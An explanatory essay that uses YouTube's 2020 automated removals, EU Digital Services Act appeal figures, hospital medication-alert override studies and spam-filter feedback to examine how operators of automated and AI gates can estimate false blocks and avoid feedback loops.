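YouTube's software normally flags suspicious videos for human reviewers to check. When the pandemic sent many reviewers home in 2020, YouTube let the software remove more videos by itself instead of removing only what the remaining staff had time to check. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (YouTube, 2020) explains that the company made this choice knowing that it would take down some acceptable videos. The company accepted the lowest accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

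Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) gives the number of removals in the second quarter, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives the number of appeals:

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | About half as many | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
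| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Appeals rose roughly in line with removals, so creators appealed about 3% of removals in both quarters. The fall in accuracy showed up in the share of appeals that succeeded, not in the appeal rate. Creators may have had less reason to appeal because YouTube had mostly stopped issuing strikes, which count against a creator's account, for videos it removed without human review.

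If the reinstatements were correct, at least 161,000 (1.4%) of the 11.4 million removals were mistakes. If the removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 5.7 million were mistakes. The true figure could be anywhere in that range, and appeals data cannot narrow it.

The episode is useful as a natural experiment because the pandemic forced the change, not a new view of the software's quality. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people were presumably uploading different videos during lockdown, and YouTube revised its appeals count in June 2020 to exclude appeals against other actions, such as age restrictions. If the first-quarter total still included those appeals, the success rate for that quarter is too low, and part of the apparent doubling comes from the change in counting.

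Human review before removal seems to have prevented far more mistakes than appeals later corrected. In a normal quarter, YouTube's reviewers cleared millions of videos that the software had flagged, while appeals restored 161,000 videos even in this exceptional quarter. Most AI gates block without human review, as YouTube's software did that spring, so their operators should expect appeals to recover only a small part of what the gates wrongly block.

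### Millions of reversals in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge a platform's moderation decisions, first with the platform itself and then with an independent dispute body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, compiled the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025:

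| Service | Complaints | Fully or partly reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| All large services that published outcomes | 45.3 million | 39.1% |

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing in these reports to a self-graded error rate. But it is very different from a false-block rate because it covers only contested decisions. To calculate a false-block rate, we would also need to know how many wrong removals nobody contested and how many acceptable posts people uploaded.

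The reversal rate also depends on who complains, so YouTube's 9.6% rate does not show that it makes fewer mistakes than TikTok. In the same six months, YouTube issued about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", so it was evidently receiving many complaints with no chance of success. If half of its seven million complaints were of this kind, the reversal rate for the rest would be about 19%.

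Some reversals do not correct a mistake. A marketplace may remove a listing because a safety certificate is missing, then restore it when the seller sends one. Similarly, an action gate may block a push to an unfamiliar repository until the user explains that the company owns it. The block may have been reasonable without that information.

Reversals are better as a minimum count of mistakes. TikTok's figures imply that it reversed about 7.1 million of its decisions in half a year. The law separately requires platforms to report on the accuracy of the software itself, and the European Commission says that these reports should include the error rate of their automated moderation. According to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026), officials and platforms were still discussing inconsistencies and the quality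 of the reported data in December 2026.

### What the independent bodies found

Very few people take their complaints to an independent body. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in those six months, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The independent bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the disputes they decided.

Much of that percentage may have little to do with moderation. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) breaks down the decisions of one such body, based in Dublin:

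| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 |
| Decided for the user because the platform did not supply the content | 7,378 |

The Centre overturned 59% of the decisions it could review. The figure rises to 88% with default decisions included, but nobody at the Centre had seen the content in those cases. User Rights, a Berlin body, found 84.4% of platform decisions unjustified. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that when User Rights needed the platform to supply the restricted content, it made 66% of its decisions without full information, nearly all in the user's favour. In cases with a substantive legal review, it found 72.1% of platform decisions unjustified. Eder, Russo and colleagues work either for User Rights or for a company that sells moderation software,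 so they have an interest in the system's success.

The 59% covers more than over-blocking, because people can also complain that a platform left a harmful post up. The Centre overturned 52% of the nearly 600 removals it reviewed and 63% of the more than 2,100 decisions to leave content up. It therefore confirmed about 300 wrongful removals and more than 1,300 posts wrongly left up in a year. It overturned only 35% of the account suspensions it reviewed, of which there were fewer than 150.

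Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026, with 74% of the reviewed decisions overturned, up from 59%. The rise may mean that platforms' decisions got worse, but the mix of cases also changed. Fraud and scams became the largest category of eligible disputes, and in the earlier data the Centre overturned 80% of decisions to leave suspected fraud up.

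These bodies hear about misses because people who see a hateful post or a scam can report it. An AI gate's misses are seldom seen by anyone who would report them, so a dispute body for AI gates would hear almost entirely about false blocks. An operator that treated the body's rulings as a balanced sample of the gate's mistakes would loosen the gate too much.

An independent reviewer also needs access to the input the gate evaluated. If the operator doesn't keep blocked requests, or won't share them, the reviewer can only rule by default, and a default ruling is useless as a training label. A ruling doesn't guarantee a remedy, either. In User Rights' cases, the handling of the content ultimately matched the recommendation nearly 90% of the time on TikTok and about 13% of the time on Meta's platforms. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms could use the rulings to adjust thresholds and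 train moderators, but they give no example of a platform whose error rate fell after doing so.

### Medication warnings that doctors override

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, excessive doses and dangerous drug combinations. In most systems the doctor can dismiss the warning and carry on, so every warning produces a human response. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of warnings.

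Overrides don't reliably indicate false alarms, because other clinicians who checked them often disagreed with the decision. Across the studies, these reviewers judged 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate. The range was 63–100% for allergy warnings and 0–95% for drug interaction warnings. The latter is so wide that the hospital, the drugs and the reviewers' criteria must matter a great deal.

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports the lowest overall share of appropriate overrides. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 kidney-related drug warnings, but only 85 of the 289 overrides that the researchers examined were appropriate. If that sample was typical, prescribers rightly overrode about 23 of every 100 warnings and wrongly overrode about 55, so a hospital that treated every override as proof of a false alarm would be wrong about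 seven times in ten.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that 68.2% of 496 overrides of drug-interaction warnings were appropriate, even though it sampled only the 62 prescribers who overrode warnings most often. Sometimes the software is at fault, as in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, which found that only 28 of 382 warnings (7.3%) were clinically relevant, though it deliberately covered drugs whose warnings doctors often dismissed.

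A warning can be useful even when a doctor is right to override it. In Poly and colleagues' review, one of the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding warnings was that they would monitor the patient. A doctor who prescribes the drug but orders extra blood tests because of the warning has overridden it and still benefited from it. If the log records only "overridden", researchers cannot tell that doctor from one who dismissed the warning without reading it.

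Five of the 23 studies examined harm from drugs, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides. AI operators who let users approve a blocked action face the same ambiguity, but they can ask users for their reason. An approval suggests that the gate made a mistake only if the user says it misclassified the action, not if the user understands the risk and accepts it.

### Removing the override

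Between August 2006 and February 2007, researchers in Philadelphia randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to usual practice or to a "nearly hard stop", a warning that almost blocks the prescription. The warnings appeared when clinicians prescribed warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can dangerously increase its effect. Clinicians gave up the prescription after 57.2% of the hard stops (111 of 194), compared with 13.5% of the warnings in the other group (20 of 148).

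The University of Pennsylvania's review board ended the trial early because four patients in the hard-stop group had waited too long for a drug they needed. According to Penn Medicine, none of them came to harm. If clinicians in the hard-stop group had given up prescriptions at the same rate as the ordinary group, they would have given up about 26 of the 194, so the hard stop prevented roughly 85 more. That is one known delay for every 21 additional prescriptions stopped, and nobody knows how many of the 85 would have injured a patient.

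This is the closest parallel in medicine to a false block by an AI gate. Doctors had been quietly correcting the warning's errors, so those errors became more serious once doctors could no longer override it, even if its error rate did not change. An operator that removes an override should expect the same effect and should provide a fast route to a person for urgent cases.

### Pruning the warnings

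Hospitals have tried to reduce false alarms in two main ways: by deciding which warnings matter medically, and by learning from what doctors ignore.

In one trial, nine Dutch intensive care units switched, in random order, to software that warned only about drug combinations the researchers considered high-risk for intensive care patients. Doctors then gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations (95% interval 5–18%). *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* also reports that patients had shorter stays in intensive care and that staff properly monitored more of the remaining risky combinations. Getting fewer warnings apparently made doctors pay more attention to the important ones.

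However, only five of the nine units had interaction warnings before the trial. In the other four, the trial introduced warnings instead of pruning them, so part of the benefit may have come from having any warnings at all. Evidence in this field is generally not strong. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that only 2 of 13 randomised trials had properly concealed which group the next participant would join.

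Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020), in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, trained a model on doctors' responses to reminders to offer the shingles vaccine. In December 2018, only 6.4% of these reminders in their New York hospital system led to an order. The model, which retrained every day, predicted whether a doctor would respond to a given reminder, based partly on that doctor's past behaviour, and hid the reminders least likely to get a response.

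The researchers switched the system on and off in alternate weeks for six weeks:

| | System on | System off |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders hidden | 43.7% | None |
| Vaccine orders per week | 326.3 | 331.3 |
| Reminders that doctors acted on per week | 1,118.3 | 1,166.3 |

Hiding more than 40% of the reminders made no statistically significant difference to orders. This is good evidence that responses to reminders can be used to identify the ones that achieve nothing. But each condition had only three weeks, so the trial could easily have missed a small fall in vaccinations, and it did not measure cases of shingles.

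The model also learned to predict what doctors would do rather than what patients needed. If a doctor habitually ignored the reminder, the model would tend to hide it, even though it might eventually have worked for some of that doctor's patients. This may be acceptable for a vaccine that the doctor can offer at the next visit. But an action gate trained the same way would stop flagging the dangerous commands that users routinely approve.

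A safer use of responses is to find badly written rules. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* trained a model on nearly three million warnings at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, then identified the circumstances that predicted staff would dismiss one. The researchers judged 96 of the resulting suggestions for changing the rules to be helpful, meaning that they matched a change the hospital had already made or were clinically correct. They estimated that these changes would have prevented 9.3% of the warnings.

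Some of the faults that such reviews uncover are simple. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt to verify a patient's usual medicines that appeared when doctors opened the process before pharmacists had finished their part. The doctors could not have fixed this by paying more attention. An AI operator could search its overrides for clusters in the same way and have someone decide whether each cluster reflects a bad rule or a bad habit, without assuming that any individual override was correct.

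### What "not spam" reports can and cannot do

Early statistical spam filters worked by counting words. Suppose a word appears in 200 of 10,000 spam messages and 10 of 10,000 legitimate ones. Because the word is 20 times as common in spam, the filter treats it as strong evidence of spam. If recipients then mark another 190 messages containing the word as "not spam", it appears in 200 of 10,190 legitimate messages, about the same rate as in spam, and the filter stops treating it as evidence. Modern filters are more complicated, but they can also use such reports as labels.

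Honest "not spam" reports teach a filter that a medical term or a foreign name is harmless, but dishonest reports change its counts in the same way. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on preventing abuse, described at least four large attempts over a few months to shift Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". The attempts show that spammers thought it was worth faking these reports, but they don't show how far the filter moved.

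One defence is to give more weight to people whose past reports have proved right. If reporters err independently and the two answers start out equally likely, the best weight for someone who is right with probability a is

w = ln(a / (1 − a)).

A person who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right 90% of the time gets about 2.2. Suppose 900 new accounts call a message legitimate and 100 established users call it spam. A simple count would label the message legitimate. If the service assumes that new accounts are right 51% of the time and established users 90% of the time, each new account gets a weight of 0.04, and the weighted vote is 220 for spam and 36 for legitimate.

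Weighting isn't enough, because 9,000 such accounts would have a total weight of 360 and would still decide the outcome. The formula assumes that reporters make mistakes independently, but coordinated accounts don't. The service also needs to cap the influence of any one group, for example by counting accounts with a common origin as a handful of people. Bursztein recommended such a limit so that no small group of users could supply a large share of the training data, and advised comparing a retrained filter with the previous one before releasing it.

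Both defences disadvantage some honest people. New users' feedback carries little weight, and a cap may silence a real community whose members share a legitimate complaint. The service should measure people's reliability against carefully reviewed items rather than by how often they agree with the majority, which would discount those who correctly recognise friendly slang that most reporters misread.

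User reports are harder to trust for AI gates than for spam filters. Someone who marks an email as "not spam" has reason to be truthful, because they are usually the person the spam would have harmed. A report of a wrongful block by an AI gate comes from the person whose request was blocked, who may have been attempting something harmful. An operator can safely let a company's corrections change what the gate allows on that company's own systems, as Claude Code's trusted lists do. Corrections that would change the gate for everyone need an independent check, particularly when wrongly allowing an action would harm people outside the company.

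### Have deployed filters fallen into feedback loops?

In theory, a filter trained on its own decisions can drift, and the Oakland policing simulation showed how. There is much less direct evidence from deployed systems. None of the studies of the moderation and hospital systems described above followed a filter through repeated retraining and measured whether its own decisions had made it worse.

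The vaccine system could have created a feedback loop, because a doctor who ignored reminders during a busy month would see fewer of them afterwards and have fewer chances to show renewed interest. Chen and colleagues note that they could not measure how doctors would have responded to the hidden reminders. But the trial still collected data on such reminders in the weeks when the system was off, because every reminder appeared then. The system also never hid reminders at a patient's first primary care visit. A permanent version would have no off weeks, but the hospital could get similar data by always showing a small random share of reminders. That would do little harm here, whereas an AI gate could let through a random share of the actions it would normally block only if their harm were mild and reversible.

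YouTube could have created another feedback loop in 2020, when its software removed videos without human review. The company says it needs human review to train its software, but these removals received a human label only if the creator appealed, which happened less than 3% of the time. Software trained on that quarter's removals as if they were all correct would have learned to repeat the mistakes among them. YouTube has not said that it trained its software this way, and its figures are not enough to tell whether later versions got worse.

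Frequent false alarms can also turn overriding into a habit, so that clinicians miss real warnings, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. The kidney study is consistent with this: prescribers who had triggered more than 20 warnings overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for those who had triggered fewer. This is weak evidence of habit, because the prescribers with more warnings may have had different patients. If habit is the cause, a filter with many false alarms gradually makes the human labels needed to correct it less reliable.

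To detect a feedback loop in an AI gate, an operator would have to keep one version unchanged, retrain another on its own reviewed decisions for several rounds, and compare both on a fresh audit sample after each round. Without the unchanged version, the operator could not tell whether retraining had made the gate worse or attackers and users had changed their behaviour in ways that made the traffic harder to classify.
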